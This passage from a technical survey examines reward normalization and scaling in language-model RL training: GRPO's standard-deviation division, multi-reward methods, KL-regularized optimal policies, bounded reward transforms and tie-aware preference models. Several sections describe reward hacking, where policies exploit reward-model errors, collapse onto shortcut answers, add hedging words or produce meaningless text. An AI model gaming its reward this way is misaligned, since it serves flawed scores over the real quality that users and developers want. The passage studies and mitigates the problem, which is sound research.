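In groups of realistic size, the shift is smaller, because most groups for very hard or very easy problems have answers that are all correct or all wrong, and these groups produce no update. For a problem with success rate p and a group of size G, the probability of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 66% when p is 5% and G is 8. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. At that group size, 44% of the problems would produce no update, a waste that DAPO avoids by resampling.

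The simulation trained 6,000 separate success probabilities, each with a single parameter, instead of a language model. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems had risen to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. GRPO's coefficients are at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's for every mixed group, so unless the learning rates offset this difference, part of GRPO's lead came from larger updates overall.

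### When division magnifies errors

With right-or-wrong rewards and G = 8, the standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong answers lies between 0.33 and 0.5. With a reward model's scores, it can be arbitrarily close to zero. If seven answers score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, GRPO gives them nearly the same advantages as seven wrong answers and one right one, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. The 0.001 difference may well be reward model error.

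Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, model each score as true quality plus an error. If the true qualities of a prompt's answers have variance F and the errors have variance τ², the scores have a variance of about F + τ². GRPO rescales this variance to 1 for every prompt, regardless of how much of it comes from errors. If the errors are equally large for two prompts but the answers to the second are much more alike in quality, errors make up a larger share of the second prompt's rescaled variance.

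| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Errors' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1 | 0.01 | |
| Variance of errors | 0.04 | 0.04 | |
| Variance of advantages without division | 1.04 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Variance of advantages after division | 1 | 1 | 42% |

Per-prompt division does harm by giving prompt 2 as much weight as prompt 1, even though 80% of the variance in prompt 2's scores is error. It doesn't make either prompt's advantages less reliable, since it scales true differences and errors by the same factor. Batch-wide division would leave error's share of the variance across both prompts at 7%, because it divides both prompts' advantages by the same number.

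Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a related bound for GRPO's estimate of a prompt's gradient from G samples:

mean squared error ≥ (1/G) · (τ² / Var(x)) · E[‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²]

where Var(x) is the prompt's reward variance. They conclude that noise grows in inverse proportion to reward variance. But Var(x) includes the errors, so the ratio τ² / Var(x) can't exceed 1. It is 0.04 for prompt 1 and 0.8 for prompt 2. The bound therefore has a ceiling, which it reaches when a prompt's score differences consist entirely of error. Such a prompt still pulls on the policy about as hard as an informative one.

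Li and colleagues tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a published Bradley-Terry reward model. They tested it on the reward model's score alone and on two rewards that multiply the score by a measure of how much an answer differs from the others in its group. The table shows results with and without division. It lists length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on the creative writing prompts of ArenaHard 2.0. The last column counts answers with distinct meanings on a diversity benchmark.

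| Reward | AlpacaEval: with → without | Creative writing: with → without | Distinct answers: with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The evidence is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues trained one model per setting and the error margins for creative writing overlap in every row. They also didn't measure the reward model's errors, so the experiment supports the noise explanation but doesn't rule out others. They found that the division made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, as expected under the noise explanation when rewards have no errors.

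Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of a large reward model error. Suppose four answers should score 3, 1, 1 and −1, but the reward model gives the worst one 99. Without division, that answer has an advantage of 73, which can dominate the whole batch. GRPO reduces the advantage to 1.73, the largest value possible in a group of four. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that the limit for a group of G answers is √(G − 1), but also shows that an outlier distorts the rest of the group. Here the other three answers get advantages of −0.55, −0.59 and −0.59, so the update pushes the best answer down almost as hard as the two mediocre ones.

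### The case for dividing

The experiments in *RAGEN-2* favor division, despite the bound. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and GRPO's average success rate was 67.5%, compared with 55.8% for Dr. GRPO. Almost the whole gap comes from FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses ice and sometimes slides in a random direction. GRPO reached 70.9% on FrozenLake and Dr. GRPO 23.2%, while the two were within one point of each other on the other three tasks. This contradicts the simple rule that division hurts when rewards are noisy, because FrozenLake is the only one of the four tasks with random outcomes.

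In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to divide by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. In gradient-based training, the largest safe step depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Higher curvature requires shorter steps. For right-or-wrong rewards and a simplified policy, they prove that, within a small region around the current parameters, the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. Training can therefore take longer steps on prompts with low reward variance, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens those steps.

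Dividing by the standard deviation improves their guarantee for how quickly the gradient shrinks if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. For right-or-wrong rewards it can't exceed 0.5, and it was well below 0.4 in the training runs where they measured it. The proof assumes exact gradients and one correct answer per question. It also assumes that updates for different prompts don't interfere, which was roughly true at the start of their runs but less so by the end.

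They then compared the three options on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per prompt and always subtracting the prompt's mean. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

| Divide by the standard deviation of | 1.5B model, GSM8K easy | 1.5B model, GSM8K hard | 1.5B model, MATH level 2 | 7B model, MATH levels 1–5 |
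|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| The whole batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| Nothing | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, per-prompt division scored highest on all three sets, beating no division by 2.1 to 4.2 points. All methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the choice of learning rate didn't favor GRPO. Ge and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the training problems, and there the three options were too close to separate.

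The training problems, rather than model size, are probably the reason. The larger model solved 68% of them before training began, so most groups had all answers right or all wrong, and the remaining problems were similar in difficulty. Division can only shift weight between groups with both right and wrong answers. For groups of eight, the largest shift is a factor of 0.5/0.33, or about 1.5, and the optimizer cancels most of any factor that all prompts share. When Ge and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, per-prompt division finished about 6 points ahead of no division on a separate set of competition problems. That was a single run with a small test set, but it agrees with the results for the smaller model.

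Most of these findings can be reconciled because low variance means different things for different rewards. If a program checks the answers, low variance in a mixed group means that the policy rarely succeeds or rarely fails. The difference between the answers is real, and extra weight on a rare success can help. If a reward model scores the answers, low variance often means that they are about equally good and that the remaining score differences are largely errors. Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies differences by a limited factor in the first case and a nearly unlimited one in the second. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group of 16 answers can't fall below 0.24, so division can't turn a negligible difference into a large one. FrozenLake fits this account because its reward is still 0 or 1, even though luck affects which attempts succeed.

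For a learned reward model, dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation looks safer on this evidence, provided the algorithm subtracts each prompt's mean first. It keeps near-identical answers from getting as much weight as clearly different ones. It fails if nearly all prompts in a batch have tiny score differences, as can happen late in training, because the batch's standard deviation is then tiny too. A running standard deviation changes more slowly and still reflects the larger differences from earlier batches. But if it includes differences between prompts, it shrinks all margins, as in the earlier two-prompt batch.

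Another option is to keep the per-prompt division and drop the prompts with the lowest reward variance. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this raised GRPO's success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%, while Dr. GRPO's rate stayed at about 12%. On FrozenLake, it lowered GRPO's rate by 3 percentage points. PPO gained even more than GRPO on Sokoban, so dropping these prompts must do more than protect against inflated errors.

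### Adding several rewards

Training often combines several rewards, such as one for correct answers, one for the right format and one for staying within a length limit. The usual method adds them and applies GRPO to the sum. Scale still matters in this case because GRPO's division rescales every reward in the sum by the same factor. If a developer adds a helpfulness score with margins like L's to a safety score with margins like S's, helpfulness still has ten times the influence of safety after the division.

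The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards whose sum has a variance of 15.6. One of the rewards has a variance of 14.2, about 91% of the total, so it largely determines the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the other two.

Normalizing the summed reward can also give the same advantages to cases that a developer would want to distinguish. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two answers, each scored with two rewards that are either 0 or 1. The sums can be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. The second case should produce a stronger update, because one answer satisfies both criteria and the other satisfies neither. GRPO produces advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases, because with two answers it keeps only the sign of the difference between their summed rewards.

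Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them:

A(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · (r_k(x, y) − r̄_k(x)) / s_k(x)

Here w_k is the weight of reward k. A final normalization over the batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Before that step, and with equal weights, the two cases now give advantages of ±1 and ±2. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, GDPO is the same as GRPO up to a constant factor for the whole batch. GDPO therefore doesn't help with the noise problem in that case.

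GDPO does not separate every case that Liu and colleagues expect it to. In one of their examples, three answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Each answer's rewards sum to 1, so all three advantages are zero under GRPO. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages, but with equal weights each answer's two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so the advantages are zero under GDPO too.

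The main comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call external tools, such as search functions. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

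The run without division learned to call the right tools almost as well as GRPO but ended up never producing the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible cause is that the two rewards have different ranges. Suppose all four answers to a prompt have a correctness reward of −3 and only one has the right format. Without division, that answer's advantage is 0.75. If instead one answer scores 3 on correctness, the others score −3 and the format doesn't vary, the best answer's advantage is 4.5, six times as large. GRPO gives the best answer an advantage of 1.73 in both cases, so the format reward has its full effect whenever correctness is equal. This could explain why the model learned the format slowly without division. It doesn't explain why the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 4.7% to zero, so instability may have played a part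 too.

GDPO makes the developer's weights independent of the original reward scales, but the weights still don't determine what the policy learns. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long. Under GRPO, this is partly because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight when all answers to a prompt are equally correct and only the length reward varies. GDPO applies the weight after the per-prompt division, so the division doesn't cancel it, but its results also barely changed, because the length limit was much easier to satisfy than the math problems were to solve.

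Changing the reward itself worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, but 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit.

Normalizing each reward separately also leaves correlations between rewards in place. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes how these correlations affect the summed advantage. If two of three equally weighted rewards always agree and the third is unrelated to them, the summed advantage has twice the covariance with each of the matching rewards as with the third. A developer who includes two near-duplicate quality scores therefore unintentionally doubles the weight of quality. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that conflicting rewards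 still interfere with each other under GDPO because it combines them into one advantage.

Li and colleagues multiplied the quality score by a diversity score between 0 and 1, which avoided adding rewards of different sizes. In their comparison, this did about as well as adding the two normalized rewards, with a win rate of 55.2% against 53.2% on AlpacaEval, and it required no weights. But with a product, which answer wins can depend on the prompt's offset. Suppose two answers both have a quality score of 2, and their diversity scores are 1 and 0.5. The products are 2 and 1, so the more distinctive answer wins. If the offset lowers both quality scores to −2, the products are −2 and −1, so the less distinctive answer wins.

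## How reward size sets the policy under a KL penalty

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can make two reward models train a policy at similar speeds, but under a KL penalty, the size of the rewards also affects which policy is optimal.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes E[r] − β · KL is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence from the reward.

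*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the score gives r = β · log(π\*/π₀) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy.

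Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

An offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, since it shifts every answer's score equally. The reward r and the KL coefficient β matter only through r/β, so multiplying all scores by k has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by k. If answer A outscores answer B by some margin, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(margin/β). At β = 1, this factor equals the odds that annotators prefer A to B, if the margin is calibrated. A margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

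The table shows the optimal policies for models L, S and T at β = 1.

| | A (best) | B | C (worst) | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model L | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Model S | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Model T | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

The policy hardly moves under S. It moves as far under T as under L, but the second-best answer, B, ends up most likely even though T ranks every pair correctly. B starts out 1.5 times as likely as A, and T's margin of 0.1 raises A's odds against B by only 11%. A overtakes B only if the margin exceeds β · log(0.3/0.2), which is 0.41 at β = 1.

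Whether T's policy is bad depends on the ground truth reward. If A and B really are almost equally good, giving B more often does little harm. If L's scores are the true quality, T's policy averages 1.25, compared with 1.35 for L's policy, 0.76 for S's and 0.70 for the starting policy.

### Choosing β

Lowering β to 0.1 fixes the problem with S completely, because S then gives exactly the policy that L gives at β = 1. Lowering β can't fix T, because it multiplies all the margins by the same factor. Once β falls below 0.25, A becomes more likely than B, but by then the probability of C is down to 0.04%. At β = 0.1, A has the same odds over B as under L, but the probability of C is about three in a billion.

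A single β also can't suit prompts whose scores differ in scale. Suppose one prompt has L's scores and another has S's. At β = 1, the policy improves on the first prompt but barely changes on the second. At β = 0.1, it improves on the second but gives answer A to the first 99.99% of the time. Its responses to the first prompt then have almost no variety, and any error in A's score affects nearly all of them.

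If the scores of the starting policy's answers to a prompt x are normally distributed with variance Var(x), the optimal policy raises the average score by Var(x)/β, at a KL divergence of Var(x)/(2β²) from the starting policy. Reward variance therefore affects how far the policy moves as well as how fast. With the same β, a prompt whose scores have ten times the standard deviation produces a hundred times the KL divergence.

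In this case the gain in score is also proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention that earlier RLHF experiments found roughly this pattern during training, and that their own theory did not yet explain it. Normally distributed scores would produce this pattern if training passed close to the optimal policies for smaller and smaller values of β.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, 2025) remove differences in scale by replacing each score with its quantile among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. Their method trains the policy to match the formula for π\* directly, which requires knowing Z(x). With ordinary scores, a few very high ones dominate Z(x). For normally distributed scores with a variance of 1 and β = 0.1, they estimate that measuring Z(x) would take about 10^40 sampled answers. With quantiles,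 Z(x) is β · (e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, as long as ties are rare.

A given β then has the same effect on every prompt. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy always has a KL divergence of 1.3, and no answer can become more than about ten times as likely as it was. However, quantiles discard the margins, so L, S and T would all lead to the same policy. The method also has to generate and score a set of starting answers for each prompt, and it worked better with more of them.

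On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before training. DPO learns only from pairs, so the comparison doesn't show what the quantiles themselves contributed.

### How close training comes to the optimum

Developers often use values of β far below 1. At β = 0.02, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 5 × 10^21, so the optimal policy almost always gives the top-scoring answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer keeps a nonzero probability under a KL penalty, but that probability can be negligible. Under L at β = 0.1, for example, C has a probability of five in a billion. The proof therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the policy can't collapse onto a few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized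 Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that such a loss of variety follows from the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

The KL penalty also does little to stop a policy from dropping answers. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives answer A has a KL divergence of only log(1/0.2), or 1.6. *ARMOR* (2026) describes how a policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts that the starting policy already used, without a large penalty. Raising β to 1.0 penalized all changes to the policy, including useful ones.

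A real policy may also be unable to represent π\*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this at β = 0.02 with a very simple policy that chooses each token based only on the previous one. After training, 99.6% of its outputs were valid, but its total variation distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same kind of policy could have reached a distance of 0.36. Language models are far more flexible, so the gap may be smaller for them.

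Training can also stop long before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the policy reached a given KL divergence. The penalty raised the reward model's score at that divergence but not the true reward. With early stopping, the overall scale of rewards matters mainly because it affects how fast the policy trains, though the relative sizes of margins still matter.

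### When one score is far too high

Because the score is in the exponent, a single large scoring error can dominate the optimal policy. Suppose the starting policy writes a fourth answer, D, once in a thousand samples. D is worthless, but model L mistakenly gives it a score of 10. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes D 89% of the time.

Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers would hardly reveal the problem, since D appears in only about 0.3% of pairs of different answers. The problem would be much smaller with best-of-N. With N = 64, it selects D only when one of the samples is D, which happens 6% of the time. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, while the KL-regularized optimum made D almost 900 times as likely.

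Transforming the scores can limit this damage. The table shows the optimal policy for L's scores with and without three common transformations. The two that use σ first subtract a reference score, here B's score of 1.

| Reward | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Ceiling: min(r, 2) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| Sigmoid: σ(r − 1) | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
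| Log-sigmoid: log σ(r − 1) | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

The transformations limit what the policy gains by exploiting the error, but they don't correct the ranking. D still has the highest score in every row, tied with A under the ceiling. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid also shrink the margins between the other answers, so the example uses a smaller β for them.

### The log-sigmoid reward

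In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a goal for the policy. They call an answer good if an annotator would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want the trained policy to be proportional to

π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

Comparing this with the formula for π\* shows that the reward should be log P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(good) is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score, so the reward is log σ(r − r_ref). It rises almost linearly with r while an answer is much worse than the reference and levels off once the answer is better.

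Suppose annotators would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues consider the smaller change more sensible, since people would see little difference between the two answers and a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

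They tested the method with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was a stock refusal. They trained policies with many values of β and compared them at equal KL divergence, so a difference in overall reward scale can't explain the results. The log-sigmoid did better at every KL divergence according to two judges. It also led to fewer very low and very high scores, and less use of shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional.

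Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because an offset cancels. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse. The undetermined offset doesn't cancel inside a nonlinear function, so it sets where the reward levels off. Finding suitable references takes extra computation. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained two further models to predict the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores.

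The log-sigmoid also changes what happens when developers add rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the references for helpfulness and a 90% chance for harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the log-sigmoid raises the balanced answer's odds over the other by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. This is because the sum is now the log of the probability that an answer beats the references on both, assuming the two judgments are independent for any given answer.

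### Bounded rewards

The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues for a reward that is bounded on both sides, rises quickly at first and then levels off. It uses P(good) rather than its logarithm, averaging σ(r − r_ref) over one or more reference answers sampled from the starting policy.

They compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch. The length-adjusted win rates are against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

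| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
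| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores ruined the policy. It answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and poetic words. Clipping failed just as badly, so bounding the scores isn't enough. One possible reason is that the clipping limits depend on a running mean, which can rise along with the scores of a policy that exploits errors.

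The experiment doesn't separate the shape of the reward from its size. All methods used the same KL coefficient, β = 0.005. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it shrinks every margin at least fourfold, which has a similar effect to raising β. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO normalizes advantages, but only after subtracting the KL penalty, so normalization doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. When they kept the raw scores and raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the win rate also improved. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that shape matters, because they compared policies at equal KL divergence.

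Results with GRPO partly separate the effect of reward size from the sigmoid's other effects, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes most of the difference in overall size. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training on raw scores, while training with the sigmoid ended at about 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's larger benefit under PPO to the value function, which has trouble learning to predict very large rewards.

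The sigmoid also helped because the reward model was least reliable at high scores. The reward model's predicted preference over the reference answer tracked the judge's win rate up to about 80%, a margin of 1.4, but predicted it poorly above that. The method needs at least one extra answer per prompt as a reference, and one worked about as well as ten. It did little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

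### Similar in best-of-N, different in PPO

If the size of scores matters in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N, some reward models should perform similarly in best-of-N but differently in PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, with reward models trained on comparisons that several annotators had labeled.

- The soft-label model is a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of annotators who preferred each answer.
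- The majority-vote model is a Bradley-Terry model trained only on which answer most annotators preferred.
- The Gaussian model predicts a mean score and a standard deviation for each answer.

The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a published 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the ground truth reward. In best-of-N with up to 64 samples, the three reward models performed about equally well. In PPO, results with the majority-vote and Gaussian models deteriorated quickly, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The soft-label model was the least accurate of the three on RewardBench, at 71.7%, compared with 73.2% for the Gaussian model and 75.9% for the majority-vote model.

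Score size is a plausible explanation. The majority-vote model had larger margins than the soft-label model because its labels left out the annotators' disagreement. All PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.02, so larger margins made the penalty relatively weaker. The Gaussian model's scale is arbitrary, since multiplying all its means and standard deviations by the same constant doesn't change its predicted preferences.

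But the experiment doesn't establish that reward size was the cause. PPO can produce answers that the starting policy almost never would, while best-of-64 can't make any answer more than 64 times as likely. The three models may rank ordinary answers equally well but differ in how well they rank unusual ones. Rescaling the majority-vote model's scores, or comparing the policies at equal KL divergence, would help distinguish these explanations, but Fang and colleagues varied neither the scale nor the KL coefficient.

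Their own method adds two labels to each answer, showing whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. Because the thresholds are fixed numbers, the labels determine both the offset and the scale of the Gaussian model's scores. Reward models trained this way did better in best-of-N and remained stable throughout PPO. But the labels came from a stronger reward model or from large language models acting as judges, so they also added information about which answers are good. This information probably accounts for at least part of the gain, because best-of-N improved even though scale has no effect there.

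## Ties and near-ties: when a score difference should be zero

Many prompts have several equally good answers, and the correct margin between any two of them is zero. Bradley-Terry reward models rarely produce a margin of exactly zero, because they score answers on a continuous scale and their training data usually contain no ties. Even a small wrong margin can matter, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β depends on e^(margin/β). Language models that grade answers in whole numbers tend to make the opposite error and give the same grade to answers of different quality.

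### What forced choices teach

In one prompt from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The preferred answer is a question about what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one is a question about what kind of program the user wants. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses this pair as an example of a near-tie. The average margin between the two answers was only 0.003 across ten reward models trained on the dataset.

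If annotators who see no difference choose at random, their choices cancel out over many similar pairs. But they may choose out of habit. If they pick the answer with bullet points in 60% of such cases, the Bradley-Terry loss is minimized by a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for bullet points alone, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove it. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer over an equally good plain one by 58.

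In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately included ties in the training data for Bradley-Terry reward models. In most pairs, one answer followed the prompt's instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the label favored the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained with these reward models first became better at following instructions and then worse, especially with 20% hedging pairs. When asked to solve a riddle, it eventually added "possibly" to almost every sentence.

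### Adding a tie option

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. With a margin d between answers A and B and a parameter θ of at least 1, their model gives

P(A preferred) = σ(d − log θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − log θ)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. An annotator states a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds log θ. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. For θ = 2 and a margin of 1, 57.6% of annotators prefer A, 15.5% prefer B and 26.9% see a tie.

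Liu and colleagues ask what happens if annotators follow this model but the dataset doesn't allow ties. They assume that annotators choose at random when they see no difference. In the example, A then wins 57.6% of comparisons plus half of the ties, 71.0% in total. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices learns a margin of 0.90 instead of 1. In general,

learned margin = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) · e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · e^(−d))]

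| θ | Ties between equally good answers | Learned margin when the true one is 1 | Learned margin when the true one is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.90 | 4.78 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.36 | 3.41 |

Random forced choices therefore shrink margins. The reduction is never more than log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)), so small margins shrink by a larger proportion than big ones. At θ = 5, a margin that should be five times as large as another can become seven times as large. Changing β can't undo this uneven shrinkage. The formula doesn't cover habits like preferring bullet points, which create margins where none should exist.

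Liu and colleagues propose correcting the margins during training. With a small language model trained by DPO on HH-RLHF, the correction raised pairwise accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. With a larger model, the corrected policy beat ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one judge and 54% according to another. But the published algorithm appears to apply the correction in the wrong direction. It enlarges each margin before computing the loss, so the network can fit the labels with smaller margins. If the true margin is 1 and θ is 5, training would settle at 0.33, even further from the true value than the uncorrected 0.58. The gains probably have another cause, such as a change in the size of the updates.

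The other main experiment used tie labels directly. The researchers had no human-labeled ties, so they asked two language models whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and the other labeled 3,553 (about 2%). Human annotators may see many more ties. In HelpSteer2, the average human preference rounded to zero for 22% of tasks.

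Liu and colleagues then compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the Rao-Kupper model, on training sets with different shares of tied pairs. The tie-aware version did better as the share rose, and it clearly outperformed ordinary DPO when all the pairs were ties. In that case, the tie-aware policy should hardly have changed during training, because a tie label is most probable at a margin of zero, which is where DPO starts. Ordinary DPO, trained on the dataset's original choices between the same answers, therefore seems to have made its policy worse than it was before training.

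The Rao-Kupper model is an ordinal regression with three categories and thresholds at −log θ and log θ. It is the simplest case of the method that Afsharrad and colleagues later applied to strength labels. Liu and colleagues had to choose θ instead of learning it from data.

Developers can also discard near-ties before training. In *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter language model averaged 70.7% on two accuracy benchmarks when trained on preferences of every strength in a dataset, and 72.9% when trained without the weakest ones. Discarding near-ties removes misleading labels, but it doesn't teach the reward model to score equally good answers equally.

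### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Most benchmarks can't detect this problem because each of their comparisons has a single best answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset called Ties, with 102 prompts that each have one or more correct answers and several incorrect ones. One prompt, which asks for a color of the rainbow, has seven correct answers. The subset's score has two parts.

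- A prompt passes the accuracy part if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.
- It passes the margin part if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the spread between the highest and lowest correct answers.

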